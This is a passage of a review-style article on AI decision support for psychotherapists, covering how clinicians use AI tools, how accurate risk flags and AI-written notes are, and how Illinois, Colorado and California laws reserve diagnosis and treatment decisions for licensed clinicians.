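# Clinician-Controlled AI Decision Support in Psychotherapy: Epistemic Humility, Override Rights and Cultural Competence

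## What AI decision support does in psychotherapy

AI decision support in psychotherapy is software whose output informs a clinician's judgement about a client and has no effect until the clinician acts on it. The clinician may be a psychologist, counsellor, social worker or psychiatrist. Some tools transcribe and summarise sessions, while others estimate the risk that a client will get worse or propose a diagnosis or treatment. Older tools worked mainly from questionnaires and health records. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can also work from conversation, which makes up most of psychotherapy.

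Most proposals for governing these tools assume that the clinician stays responsible for the client, but they differ on how to ensure this. Some reserve certain decisions, such as diagnosis, for a person. Others require a clinician to approve each output before anyone uses it, or protect the clinician's power to reject it (an override). Still others call for software that shows how uncertain its estimates are and works for clients whose culture or language its developers knew little about.

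Use is common but far from universal. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, surveyed 1,077 psychologists and students in January and February 2026. Of the 990 who answered the question, 30.5% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, and more than a third of respondents had never used it there. The most common purpose was looking up and checking information, so the 30.5% includes many people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about a topic and never give it a client's file. Most American psychiatrists still do not use AI in practice, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026). Note-taking was the most common use, at 26%.

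### From intake to review

A client seeking help for depression may fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale scored from 0 to 27, before his first appointment. Software can combine his answers with his age, history and health record into a triage score, which helps a service decide how soon to see him and how intensive his care should be. Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist’s toolkit* that models trained on such data distinguish people with depression or anxiety from healthy controls with reasonable accuracy. A clinic's task is harder because few of the people who seek its help resemble healthy controls.

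The clinician may also receive a written brief to read before a session. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which software reads a depressed patient's record, laboratory results and intake questionnaires, compares them with the clinical literature, and lists other conditions the patient may have, risk factors and treatment options. The clinician then spends the session building rapport and listening to the patient's own account. Ruan and colleagues concede that the plan fails if checking the brief takes as much effort as the brief saves.

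During sessions, clinicians mostly use AI for record-keeping. Clinicians interviewed for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* used products such as Heidi Health and Nova Note to record sessions, produce transcripts and help prepare case notes. One said this removed the need to try to remember everything and improved contact with the client. Another used ChatGPT to translate for clients who spoke a different language when no interpreter was available. This relies on the model much more than note-taking does, because the clinician can understand the client only through its translation.

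Software can also use the transcript to summarise what the client said and to flag language that a model associates with suicidal thinking, psychosis or another danger. It may draft a diagnosis simply because the note template has a field for one. Models can predict who will respond to an antidepressant or to psychotherapy with what Roca and colleagues call moderate accuracy, and developers hope to use such predictions to choose between treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and psychodynamic therapy. Roca and colleagues stress that predicting a response is different from deciding on a treatment. An estimate that one therapy is more likely to help doesn't show whether this client wants it, can attend it, or has already tried it and disliked it.

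Between appointments, TheraTrack gathers the client's homework and mood ratings and generates a summary for the therapist. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), eight therapists, 57% of the participants, reported strong trust in these summaries, largely because they considered the task low-risk. They treated the summaries as a starting point, and one described going on to the detailed logs of the client's thought records. At review, the software compares the client's repeated questionnaire scores with the usual progress of similar clients. If the client improves more slowly than expected or looks likely to drop out, the clinician gets a progress alert and can still change the plan.

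The scoping review *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* found that clinicians consistently rated documentation and session summaries as the most acceptable uses of AI. They saw promise in screening and monitoring, and were more cautious about diagnosis, treatment decisions and crisis response. This ranking makes sense if summaries are clerical work, but less so once a clinician relies on a summary to remember the session, since whatever it omits may then also be missing from the diagnosis and risk assessment.

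The argument for accepting that danger is that AI note-taking could save time. Roca and colleagues cite preliminary reports, some of them from industry, that it cuts time spent on notes by 40–60% in certain contexts. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* is more cautious, reporting that in general medicine such tools might reduce burnout but have so far had only a modest measured effect on productivity, partly because someone has to correct the notes. In *Scribe and prejudice*, a report on social work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, Parker (2026) expects that transcription tools could free considerable time for clients but warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly. The benefit and the risk are linked, because clinicians save the most time when they skip the review.

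### The line between decision support and a therapy chatbot

A therapy chatbot is meant to treat the client through direct conversation, with no clinician in between. Roca and colleagues call this "substitutive" AI and contrast it with a "copilot", which gives information to a professional. They are presenting their own copilot, Psypilot, so they are not neutral on which is better. US state laws also treat chatbots separately from clinicians' own use of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

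Experts disagree in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* about whether AI will always need human supervision. Arthur Kleinman holds that a human being must always be involved. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on a trial of the chatbot Therabot, thinks no generative AI is ready to run a treatment unsupervised today but allows that evidence could change this. Hank Greely puts the burden of proof on AI's promoters and would stop requiring human involvement if they met it. Daniel Barron would set the level of supervision by task, with little for booking a follow-up appointment and a great deal for making a definitive diagnosis.

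Some products combine decision support with functions closer to those of a chatbot. *PsyCounAssist* (Liu, Xu and Sun, 2025) describes the system of the same name as support for counsellors. The system provides decision support when it shows the counsellor an estimate of the client's emotional state and drafts a report after the session. It acts much more like a chatbot when it sends the client supportive voice messages between sessions without real-time input from the counsellor. A function counts as decision support when a clinician must act before its output reaches the client, regardless of how the product is marketed.

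Chatbots also enter therapy through clients who use them. In Vernmark and Andersson's Swedish survey, 44.6% of respondents said they had patients or clients who used generative AI for mental health purposes.

### How a score becomes a flag

Triage scores, many risk flags and progress alerts come from classifiers. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, and developers build one from past cases whose outcome they already know. They turn each case into numbers, such as questionnaire answers, age or the frequency of certain words in the notes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

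*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Training adjusts the weights until *p* tends to be high for past cases with the outcome and low for the others. For a new client, the software computes *p* and compares it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, the software flags a client at 0.31 but not one at 0.29, though the two values are almost the same. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people in danger but also raises more false alarms.

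Someone has to choose that threshold, and users may not see the choice if it is made in the code. PsyCounAssist sorts a client's speech into "sad", "neutral" and "positive". Under the rule that Liu and colleagues give for speech alone, the software changes "neutral" to "sad" whenever the model assigns sadness any probability above zero. Classifiers of this type usually give every category some probability, so the rule, read literally, would leave almost nothing labelled neutral. The software also shows the counsellor a pop-up alert after sustained sadness or an abrupt shift in mood. Its developers report only a small pilot, in which 30 people watched material chosen to make them sad or relaxed while a wrist sensor recorded their pulse. This tested whether pulse data can distinguish the two induced moods, so it gives no evidence that the alerts help in counselling sessions.

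### Measures of accuracy

Four measures describe how well a flag works. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a clinician looking at a flag most wants to know. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among clients given a 70% probability by a well-calibrated model, about 70% have the condition.

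Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the condition is. If 20 of a service's 1,000 clients have a psychotic disorder, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 16%. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 clients have the disorder, the same tool would produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, raising the value to about 69%. A clinic therefore cannot tell from a vendor's sensitivity and specificity figures alone how often the tool's flags will be correct for its own clients.

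A sensible threshold depends on good calibration. If a service considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag everyone whose probability exceeds 10%, where the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). This reasoning fails if people given a 10% probability actually have a risk of 2% or 40%.

### How a language model produces a summary

Session summaries and written suggestions usually come from a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. To produce a summary, the software gives the model a transcript and an instruction to summarise it under certain headings, and the model generates the text that follows. The probability it assigns to "depression" as the next word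 in a note is not an estimate of how likely the client is to be depressed.

Psypilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of clinical guidelines and other curated material for passages related to the case and adds them to the model's input. Roca and colleagues intend this to reduce unsupported statements and give clinicians references they can check. They say the platform as a whole still needs independent evaluation in routine practice.

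*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) tested QUIXXS, a smartphone application, at the Charité hospital in Berlin. At least one author is affiliated with its developer. The application records the interview, and a speech-recognition model turns the audio into pseudonymised text. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, summarises the transcript in segments of about five minutes. The software then combines these summaries and uses the result to fill in a report template. Each step can lose information that later steps cannot recover. In one interview, a patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the transcript included only three of the five letters, so he appeared to have failed.

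To count errors, the researchers checked the reports against the recordings on 209 yes-or-no items. The AI reports left out an average of 33.5 relevant items per interview, compared with 6.3 for reports by the human interviewers. The AI reports also contained more unsupported items, an average of 13.2 compared with 7.0, though that difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 78% for the AI and 94% for the humans. The 78% overstates the AI's performance because most of the 209 items did not apply to any given patient. The published averages imply that a complete report would have contained about 60 items, that the AI captured fewer than half of them, and that a blank report would have scored about 71%.

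The software did best on plain facts and matched the humans perfectly on family history. It did much worse on psychopathology, the description of the patient's mental state. One simulated patient had passive wishes to be dead but no suicidal thoughts or plans. The human report recorded no disorder in the content of his thinking, but the AI report recorded hallucinations and suicidality. The humans also made mistakes. One interviewer recorded that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, while the AI report correctly recorded that she had not.

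These numbers are a rough guide at best because they come from only six simulated interviews. Newer models may omit less. Gülegen and colleagues expect real interviews to be harder because speech and emotion vary more in them.

### A bereaved client

In an invented case, a bereaved woman is in psychotherapy, and AI software drafts a summary of each session for her clinician. In one session she says that her dead mother speaks to her at night. She also says that she is a burden to her children. The summary reports "possible psychosis" but leaves out the remark about being a burden.

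## Which decisions guidelines and laws reserve for the clinician

The words "possible psychosis" in the bereaved woman's summary affect her only if someone accepts them as a finding or acts on them. Professional bodies and a growing number of American states hold that this person must be a clinician. A *reserved decision* is one that a guideline or law assigns to a clinician rather than software. Reserved decisions usually include diagnosis, crisis assessment and the choice of treatment.

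Rule-makers commonly begin by sorting tasks into three groups. Administrative tasks, such as booking appointments and billing, keep a practice running. Supplementary tasks, such as drafting therapy notes and tracking questionnaire scores, help the clinician treat a client but involve no therapeutic exchange with the client. Clinical tasks are the treatment itself, including diagnosis, guidance and emotional support. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) uses these groups. Much of the clinical group falls under its term "therapeutic communication", which covers any exchange in a professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern.

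Some tasks don't fit neatly into the legal categories. Illinois limits administrative support to tasks that "do not involve communication", but lists drafting general communications as an example. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) avoids this contradiction by excluding only therapeutic communication. Therapy notes are harder to classify. Both states treat note-writing as supplementary, but a note usually contains an assessment of the client's mental state and often a diagnosis. Software that drafts the note therefore does some clinical work, and in the Berlin test of AI-written psychiatric reports, the software tested did that work poorly.

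### What professional bodies reserve

Professional bodies agree on who is responsible for a decision, but not on how much of the work software may do before the clinician takes over.

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (June 2025) states that psychologists have an ethical duty to put patient safety first, protect privacy, promote equity and stay competent when they use AI, according to a published summary. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidance also obliges psychologists to keep decision-making authority with humans, but that the association still has no formal practice guidelines on AI.

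Cooper and colleagues wrote as a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the association's Division 29, and they state that their report is neither association policy nor a practice guideline. They are more specific than the 2025 guidance. In their view, a system that produces a diagnosis or a risk determination with no human involved is not functioning as a clinical tool. They also list benefits of AI, including software that suggests a diagnosis, helps rule out alternatives, predicts how severe a risk is and supplies a sample treatment plan. They reserve the final judgement and the responsibility for it for the clinician, but let software contribute to nearly everything that comes before.

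Guidelines and laws are stricter about crises, partly for practical reasons. A clinician whose client is in danger may have to call the local emergency department or ambulance service and complete whatever forms the state requires, while obeying confidentiality law. Some of these tasks require a licence, so an AI model would not be authorised to do them even if it predicted danger perfectly.

The Australian Psychological Society limits AI at an earlier stage. Its full guidelines are for members only, but *Using AI in psychological practice* summarises their rule that AI must not substitute for professional decision-making, formulation or clinical judgement. A formulation is the clinician's account of what caused a client's problems and what keeps them going, so two clients with the same diagnosis can have quite different formulations. Gemma Sharp, the psychologist who led the work on the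 guidelines, says some AI scribes, the tools that write session notes, now also suggest "next steps" for the client. A clinic that bought a scribe for clerical help then also gets treatment advice without having chosen it, and Sharp worries that clinicians will rely on it.

The NCPS, a British professional society for counsellors and psychotherapists, has the strictest rule on treatment plans. Under its *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools*, AI should not create them, with no exception for plans that a therapist later approves. The principles are less strict about summaries, which therapists may review at their discretion. The Australian society, by contrast, makes psychologists responsible for reviewing and editing AI-produced records and for identifying them as AI-produced. In a crisis, the NCPS expects a tool to direct the user to human support once a risk threshold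 is met and, where possible, to bring in a live intervention service.

The most complete statement of the position is the "augmented clinician" model, which Ruan and colleagues proposed as researchers, without the backing of a professional body. Under it, the clinician keeps final authority and accountability for every clinical decision. Software analyzes data, leaving work that needs empathy or ethical deliberation to people. All of this takes place within the therapeutic relationship and with the client's informed consent. Ruan and colleagues would ban AI from responding to a crisis on its own and route every alert to a professional.

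They also require that the clinician be able to examine the software's reasoning, not just approve its recommendations. They argue that a recommendation she cannot understand and defend is not clinically valid. Taken strictly, this would exclude many current tools, since Ruan and colleagues themselves describe many powerful models as opaque even to their developers.

### What therapists and clients accept

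Therapists set similar limits for themselves, though their practice is less strict than their principles. For *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 practising psychotherapists in the United States between January and May 2025. The interviewees trusted generative AI when they could steer it, check its output and delete the result, which the researchers call the "hand on the wheel" rule. One used a note-taking product called Blueprint because he could delete the transcript from its system, and said he would distrust it if the company removed that option.

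Interviewees' comfort with AI also depended on the stakes of the task. They were comfortable using it to brainstorm and draft homework because they could easily correct mistakes, and one had used ChatGPT to translate a breathing exercise into Spanish. They were much warier of using it for clinical reasoning. One refused to ask ChatGPT what was going wrong with a client and said, "I rely on people for that."

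Yet three of the 18 therapists had used AI for treatment plans, and one interviewee described using it mainly to word a goal. Another had considered asking it for a second opinion on a case. A third described asking it for three paragraphs of case conceptualisation (another term for formulation) for an imagined client with three anxiety symptoms. These therapists seem to reserve the judgement about a particular person for themselves, but accept help with wording and generic examples. This fits a rule of review and approval better than the NCPS's ban on AI treatment plans.

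Eighteen interviews can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Fourteen of the interviewees had ten years' experience or less, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks. The therapists trusted themselves with AI far more than they trusted anyone else. They worried that trainees would never learn to write notes, and half worried that clients would become too immersed in AI advice. If clinicians trust their own use of AI but doubt their colleagues', that is a reason for the profession to set the limits rather than leave them to individuals.

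Kuang and colleagues interviewed no clients, so their study describes clients' experiences only through therapists' accounts. One therapist said that clients who had talked through their symptoms with ChatGPT arrived better organised and more willing to speak. Another described a client whom ChatGPT had advised to apologise to his roommate after an argument. She thought a client might have been very angry with a therapist who gave the same advice. Sharp reports that Australian clients are "almost too willing" to consent to AI tools, which is one reason psychologists there should explain each tool separately and obtain written consent for it. None of these accounts records what clients think about software contributing to a diagnosis, which they might not accept even if they are happy to have a session transcribed.

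### How the states word the rule

In 2025 Illinois turned the profession's position into law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a licensed professional may use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and she keeps full responsibility for what it produces. She may not allow it to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
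- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The law allows AI to generate recommendations and treatment plans only with a clinician's "review and approval", but it bans AI from detecting emotions regardless of what the clinician does afterwards. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first be told what the tool is for and agree in writing. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

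The act leaves gaps by omitting both diagnosis and crisis from its list of bans. Diagnosis comes in only through the definition of therapeutic communication, which concerns exchanges with clients. A draft diagnosis that only the clinician sees is therefore covered if it counts as a "therapeutic recommendation" or as the detection of a mental state, and perhaps not otherwise. The act's definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so on its face the list binds a psychologist but not a psychiatrist who uses the same software.

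Colorado's act, which the governor signed in June 2026, explicitly covers diagnosis. A clinician may not use AI to provide, direct or guide psychotherapy, diagnosis or treatment planning unless she reviews and approves any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan, and takes part in real time whenever the AI communicates therapeutically with a client. A session with a client, a clinician and a chatbot could therefore be lawful in Colorado, but Illinois forbids it. The Colorado act does not ban using AI to detect emotions.

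Colorado also widened supplementary support. Illinois's examples include analyzing "anonymized" data to track a client's progress, but a progress alert is useless unless the clinician knows whom it concerns. Alerts that identify the client may still be permissible in Illinois because its list is open-ended. Colorado dropped the word "anonymized" and added the collection of mood ratings and intake questionnaires. In return, it requires clinicians to take responsibility for reviewing whatever the AI produces, tell new clients in writing about the prohibitions, and treat clients who refuse to let AI record them. Licensing boards can discipline clinicians who don't comply.

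Colorado's act gives no such protection to crisis assessment, which the professional bodies guard most closely. The only crisis-related functions in the act are safety planning, in which a client works out in advance what to do if he becomes suicidal, and directories of crisis resources. The act exempts tools for both, as long as they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

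The act took effect on 12 August 2026, the date its text sets if legislators adjourned on 13 May and nobody petitioned for a referendum. The Colorado General Assembly's page on the bill, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), lists the same date, and the law firm Sheppard confirms in the National Law Review that the act went into effect then. Some accounts give 1 January 2027, but that date belongs to House Bill 26-1139, a separate Colorado act on AI in insurers' reviews of care. The Colorado Hospital Association's *Issue Brief 2026 AI in Health Care* (2026) covers the two bills one after the other, which may be how the dates were confused.

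Other states word their laws differently. As the National Law Review describes these laws, Maine's is similar to Colorado's and lets AI produce recommendations and treatment plans that a clinician reviews and approves. Nevada generally bars psychotherapists from using AI for anything beyond administrative tasks. Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, bars them from using it to "determine" recommendations or treatment plans. Illinois uses the verb "generate", which plainly covers writing a draft. Rhode Island's "determine" might allow AI to write the draft as long as the clinician makes the decision, or it might rule out AI treatment plans altogether.

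Neither Illinois nor Colorado defines "review and approval", so a clinician who clicks "accept" on a draft plan after two seconds may have complied. The rule's value depends on whether clinicians notice errors when they review, which experiments can test.

Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont allow only qualified professionals to provide psychotherapy, while Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI. Digital Health Insights reports that Vermont's law, enacted in June 2026, also allows services that are part of an approved research programme.

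### California's vetoed bill

California came close to adopting the broadest version. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 began with a list similar to Illinois's. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), the June draft kept the outright ban on using AI to detect emotions or mental states and required approval for AI-generated diagnoses, assessment results and treatment plans. It also barred AI from triage and screening, which involve assessing a person's symptoms to decide how urgently they need care and at what level.

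In July the committee agreed to apply one qualifier to the whole list, "without review and approval by a licensed professional". Software could then detect emotions or screen new clients if a clinician approved the result. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* describes the final bill in the same way. The edit made the word "independent" redundant in the ban on independent therapeutic decisions, because a decision that a clinician has reviewed and approved is no longer independent.

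The bill also set out who would be responsible for using an AI tool lawfully and in a clinically appropriate way, a responsibility Illinois leaves to the clinician. The therapist would be responsible if she chose the tool herself, and her employer would be if it required or authorised the tool.

The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He objected that it would "limit a clinician's use of tools", partly by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval", as quoted in the National Law Review. He agreed that AI in healthcare needs guardrails but called for a narrower bill. In the quoted remarks, he does not dispute that a clinician should decide on treatment.

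His complaint closely resembles one that the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association made in July. They told the committee that the bill would restrict tools that help direct patients to the right care at the right time. They also said that licensing law already forbids AI from delivering psychotherapy. If they are right about licensing law, the veto mainly affected how clinicians may use AI and left the rule against AI therapists much as it was.

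Padilla has said he will reintroduce the bill. He had not done so by early October, and the next legislative session does not convene until 7 December 2026. LegiScan still listed the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 1979, will prohibit health facilities from using AI to *independently* perform the functions of a licensed professional, with limited exceptions. A hospital that let software diagnose patients with no clinician involved would break the law. According to the National Law Review's summary, however, AB 1979 has no counterpart to SB 903's requirement that a clinician approve each screening result. Because the law applies to health facilities, its effect on therapists in private practice is unclear.

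### A hopelessness flag under each law

Suppose software reads a session transcript, marks passages that a model associates with hopelessness and shows them to the clinician, who decides what they mean. The client has consented in writing, and the software never contacts the client or proposes treatment. Ruan and colleagues would accept this because the alert goes to a professional. Cooper and colleagues apparently would too.

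The tool is probably unlawful in Illinois because it exists to detect hopelessness, which is an emotion or a mental state on any ordinary reading. This is so even though the tool makes no therapeutic decisions, doesn't talk to clients and doesn't write plans. A vendor could argue that the software detects only words and leaves the clinician to identify the emotion, since the act does not define "detect". That argument is fairly strong for a search that highlights the word "hopeless", but weak for a model that infers hopelessness from "I've stopped making plans for the summer", even though a tired clinician is more likely to miss that remark.

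Illinois also permits AI to prepare therapy notes. Software may presumably record that a client said he felt hopeless, even if the law bars it from flagging the same sentence as a sign of hopelessness. In the bereaved woman's case, the label "possible psychosis" looks like detecting a mental state, but a plain record of what she said about her mother does not.

Colorado would allow the flag because its act treats analyzing data to identify trends as supplementary support, subject to a clinician's review. The other results in the table are less certain, and those for Maine, Nevada and Rhode Island rely on the National Law Review's descriptions of the statutes.

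| State | AI-written treatment plans | The hopelessness flag |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Lawful with review and approval | Probably unlawful, even with review |
| Colorado | Lawful with review and approval | Lawful with review |
| Maine | Lawful with review and approval | Probably lawful with review |
| Nevada | Generally unlawful | Probably unlawful, because it is not an administrative task |
| Rhode Island | AI may not "determine" them, with limited exceptions | Probably lawful, because it determines no treatment |
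| California | No specific approval rule after the veto | Probably lawful, because the software does not act independently |

A defender of the Illinois ban could argue that a clinician's approval means little when she cannot check the software's conclusion. That is a fair objection to software that infers sadness from a client's voice or pulse, as some counselling products try to do. It is much weaker for software that marks a passage in a transcript, because the clinician can read the passage herself and raise it with the client. Illinois treats both the same way, so it blocks a relatively checkable tool in order to block some uncheckable ones.

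### Why reserve decisions at all

The most common argument is accountability. When a client is harmed, somebody has to answer for the decision, and in psychotherapy that is usually somebody whose licence a board can suspend. In *AI in Psychological Practice*, an article for the association of American and Canadian psychology boards, Wayde reminds regulators that they "govern people, not AI". If software alone makes a diagnosis, the board has nobody to discipline, so a licensed person should always make the decision.

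Cooper and colleagues add that a clinician has strong reason to think carefully about a suicidal client, because if she misjudges him he may die and she will have to live with that, whereas the software has nothing at stake. They also fear that regular reliance on AI weakens a clinician's sense that the judgement is her own. If so, she could gradually stop feeling responsible for decisions for which she remains legally responsible.

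The argument establishes that a person must be responsible for the decision, but not that she must approve every output before it takes effect. A supervising psychologist is responsible for a trainee's work without sitting in on every session, and the law could hold a clinic liable for its screening software in the same way. The case for prior approval also requires showing that some errors are too serious to correct afterwards. A missed suicide risk is such an error, but a referral to the wrong group class is less clearly one, since the client can leave after a week.

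Holding the clinician responsible for a tool may also be unfair when her employer chose it and she cannot inspect it. Ruan and colleagues argue that opaque software makes it impossible to assign liability for errors, and Cooper and colleagues note that outside auditors often cannot examine proprietary models. SB 903 would have moved part of the responsibility to employers. Colorado's legislators took a smaller step by stating that the act's consumer-protection section does not make clinicians liable for defects attributable to a tool's developer or deployer.

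A second argument is that clinicians are better at these decisions. The therapists' associations that sponsored SB 903 told the committee that AI lacks training and clinical judgement and cannot reliably identify a crisis. People dispute how much a model understands about a client, and the answer may change as models improve. An argument from competence fails for any task that software does better. Hank Greely accepts this consequence, since he holds that promoters of AI treatment bear the burden of proof but could meet it. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, say that their case for human judgement would stand even if the technology were mature, so it has to rest on accountability and on the relationship between therapist and client.

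The evidence for that relationship comes from psychotherapy research and has little to do with AI. Ruan and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both cite findings that the therapeutic alliance, the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on goals and methods, is among the strongest predictors of whether therapy works. This is a good reason to keep therapeutic conversation with the clinician. It is also a reason to keep treatment plans with her, because she and the client come to agree on goals partly by settling a plan together. It does not justify making her approve the score on an intake questionnaire from someone she has never met, which is close to what Newsom objected to.

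### The objection that approval delays care

Approval takes up clinicians' time, and many places have too few clinicians. Nearly a third of Californians live in an area with too few providers for its patients, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting SB 903. Ruan and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people worldwide have a mental health disorder, most of them without adequate support. Cooper and colleagues accept that human oversight adds to clinicians' workload. They also report that unmet need is significantly higher among racial and ethnic minorities in the United States, so delays may most affect the people services already reach least.

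Suppose 150 people a week complete a clinic's online screening, and software sorts each of them into urgent care, routine care or self-help. If a clinician needs four minutes to approve each result, approvals take ten hours a week, the equivalent of twelve 50-minute therapy sessions. If nobody approves results at weekends, someone who completes the screening on Friday evening hears nothing until Monday, even if they only need a self-help course.

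One reply is to narrow the rule. A law could let software speed up care immediately and require approval only before it sends a person to slower or lighter care. Wrongly sending someone to self-help is the more serious screening error because it may leave them in danger without any clinician knowing, whereas wrongly marking someone as urgent gives them an appointment they did not need. If the software marked 30 of the 150 people as urgent, those 30 would no longer wait for approval. The clinic would still need eight of its ten hours for the other 120, so this compromise would reduce delay much more than workload.

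Defenders of approval can also reply to the objection about access that, if lawmakers relaxed the rules because clinicians are scarce, people in the worst-served areas would get the least-checked decisions. Ruan and colleagues, who start from the shortage, warn that commercial products are already filling the gap with little validation or oversight, and that the market may end up setting the standard of care. *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the psychology boards' association (ASPPB), welcomes AI's potential to expand access but not its use as a replacement for professional judgement. The boards still have to decide how to balance these aims for a screening form.

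If AI note-taking frees several hours a week, a clinic could use some of that time for the checking that approvals require, though there is still little evidence for savings of that size.

Services affected by the shortage disagree about SB 903. The California Behavioral Health Association co-sponsored the bill, and the County Behavioral Health Directors Association supported it. The hospital and medical associations opposed it unless amended, as did the telehealth companies Teladoc and TimelyCare. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since therapists' associations have their members' work to protect and telehealth companies profit when each clinician handles more clients.

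The hospitals' letter, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, contains no estimate of how long approval would delay care, and the sponsors' letter contains no estimate of how many errors approval would prevent. A county could measure both by running the same screening software with and without prior approval, then comparing waiting times and the number of people sent to the wrong level of care.

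## What a model may fail to understand about a client

Rules that reserve decisions for clinicians rest partly on the belief that a clinician understands something about a client that software does not. Three arguments support this belief, and people often conflate them. Cooper and colleagues combine parts of them in the single principle that models work from approximations of human experience, lack a robust ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to people, and have nothing at stake. The arguments are worth separating because better technology could answer some but not others.

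The premises of the access argument are that judging a client depends partly on things a transcript leaves out, such as a silence, a gesture or a shared history, and that the model has only the transcript or record. If both are true, the model's conclusions rest on incomplete evidence, however well it reasons.

The atypicality argument would apply even to a model with a complete record of the client. It assumes that a model learns mostly from common patterns, that some clients don't fit them, and that the output looks just as confident when the model is wrong about such a client, so the clinician has no warning.

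The relationship argument assumes that the understanding psychotherapy needs consists of taking part in a relationship with the client and having something to lose if it goes badly. A model does neither, so on this view it cannot understand a client, no matter how accurate it becomes.

### What the transcript leaves out

Most tools that summarise sessions work from text, which preserves little of a patient's tone of voice, body language and emotional state. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes sensitivity to these as part of clinical competence. Cooper and colleagues expect clinicians to protect privacy by removing identifying details before they give a case to a model, but those details are often the ones that make the case specific enough to analyse.

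Clinicians have evidence that a model lacks, but their evidence is partial too. A therapist who sees a client for 50 minutes a week knows about the rest of his week mainly from what he tells her, and she may forget some of it. The psychologist Robert Levenson, in the same collection as Barron, mentions fatigue and lapses of attention, and notes that therapists rarely have anyone double-check their work once their training ends. A good transcript is better evidence of a client's exact words than a therapist's memory, so the model often has evidence that the clinician lacks.

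Developers could narrow the gap by giving models audio and video, but this helps only if the model combines them with the words. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* reports that models often analysed a medical image and the patient's written details separately, and so reached conclusions that made no clinical sense. The models tested included ChatGPT-4o Mini and Grok 3, which newer systems have overtaken, and reading a heart trace is very different from interpreting a face in a therapy session. The law may be a more lasting obstacle, since Illinois bans clinicians from using software that infers sadness from a client's voice.

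It is easier to give a model a client's history. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Park and colleagues, who used interviews with over 1,000 people to make language models answer questions as each person would. On a general social survey, the models matched participants' answers nearly as reliably as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. A long interview evidently captures a good deal about someone's settled attitudes. But therapists often need to know what has changed since last week, and the test did not measure such changes.

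### The problem of atypicality

*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) sets out the atypicality argument in detail. The paper is about chatbots that talk directly to patients, so the argument needs some adjustment for tools that only a clinician sees.

A language model's output is "model-typical" if it is what the model usually generates for that input. If a sentence about the last king of France before the First Republic stops at "Louis", the model-typical output is "XVI". An interpretation is typical if most people in a given population would share it. Model-typical outputs are appropriate for most users because the model learned from text written by people who interpret words much as those users do. In psychiatry, such outputs can be inappropriate because a patient may interpret words differently. Most people would take "Do everyone a favour,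 please" as a mild request, but a patient prone to paranoia could take it as a threat or as an instruction to kill himself.

The main example is a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. A typical reply would be to contact the police or go into hiding. That advice is reasonable for someone a cartel is really chasing, but it may strengthen this patient's delusion.

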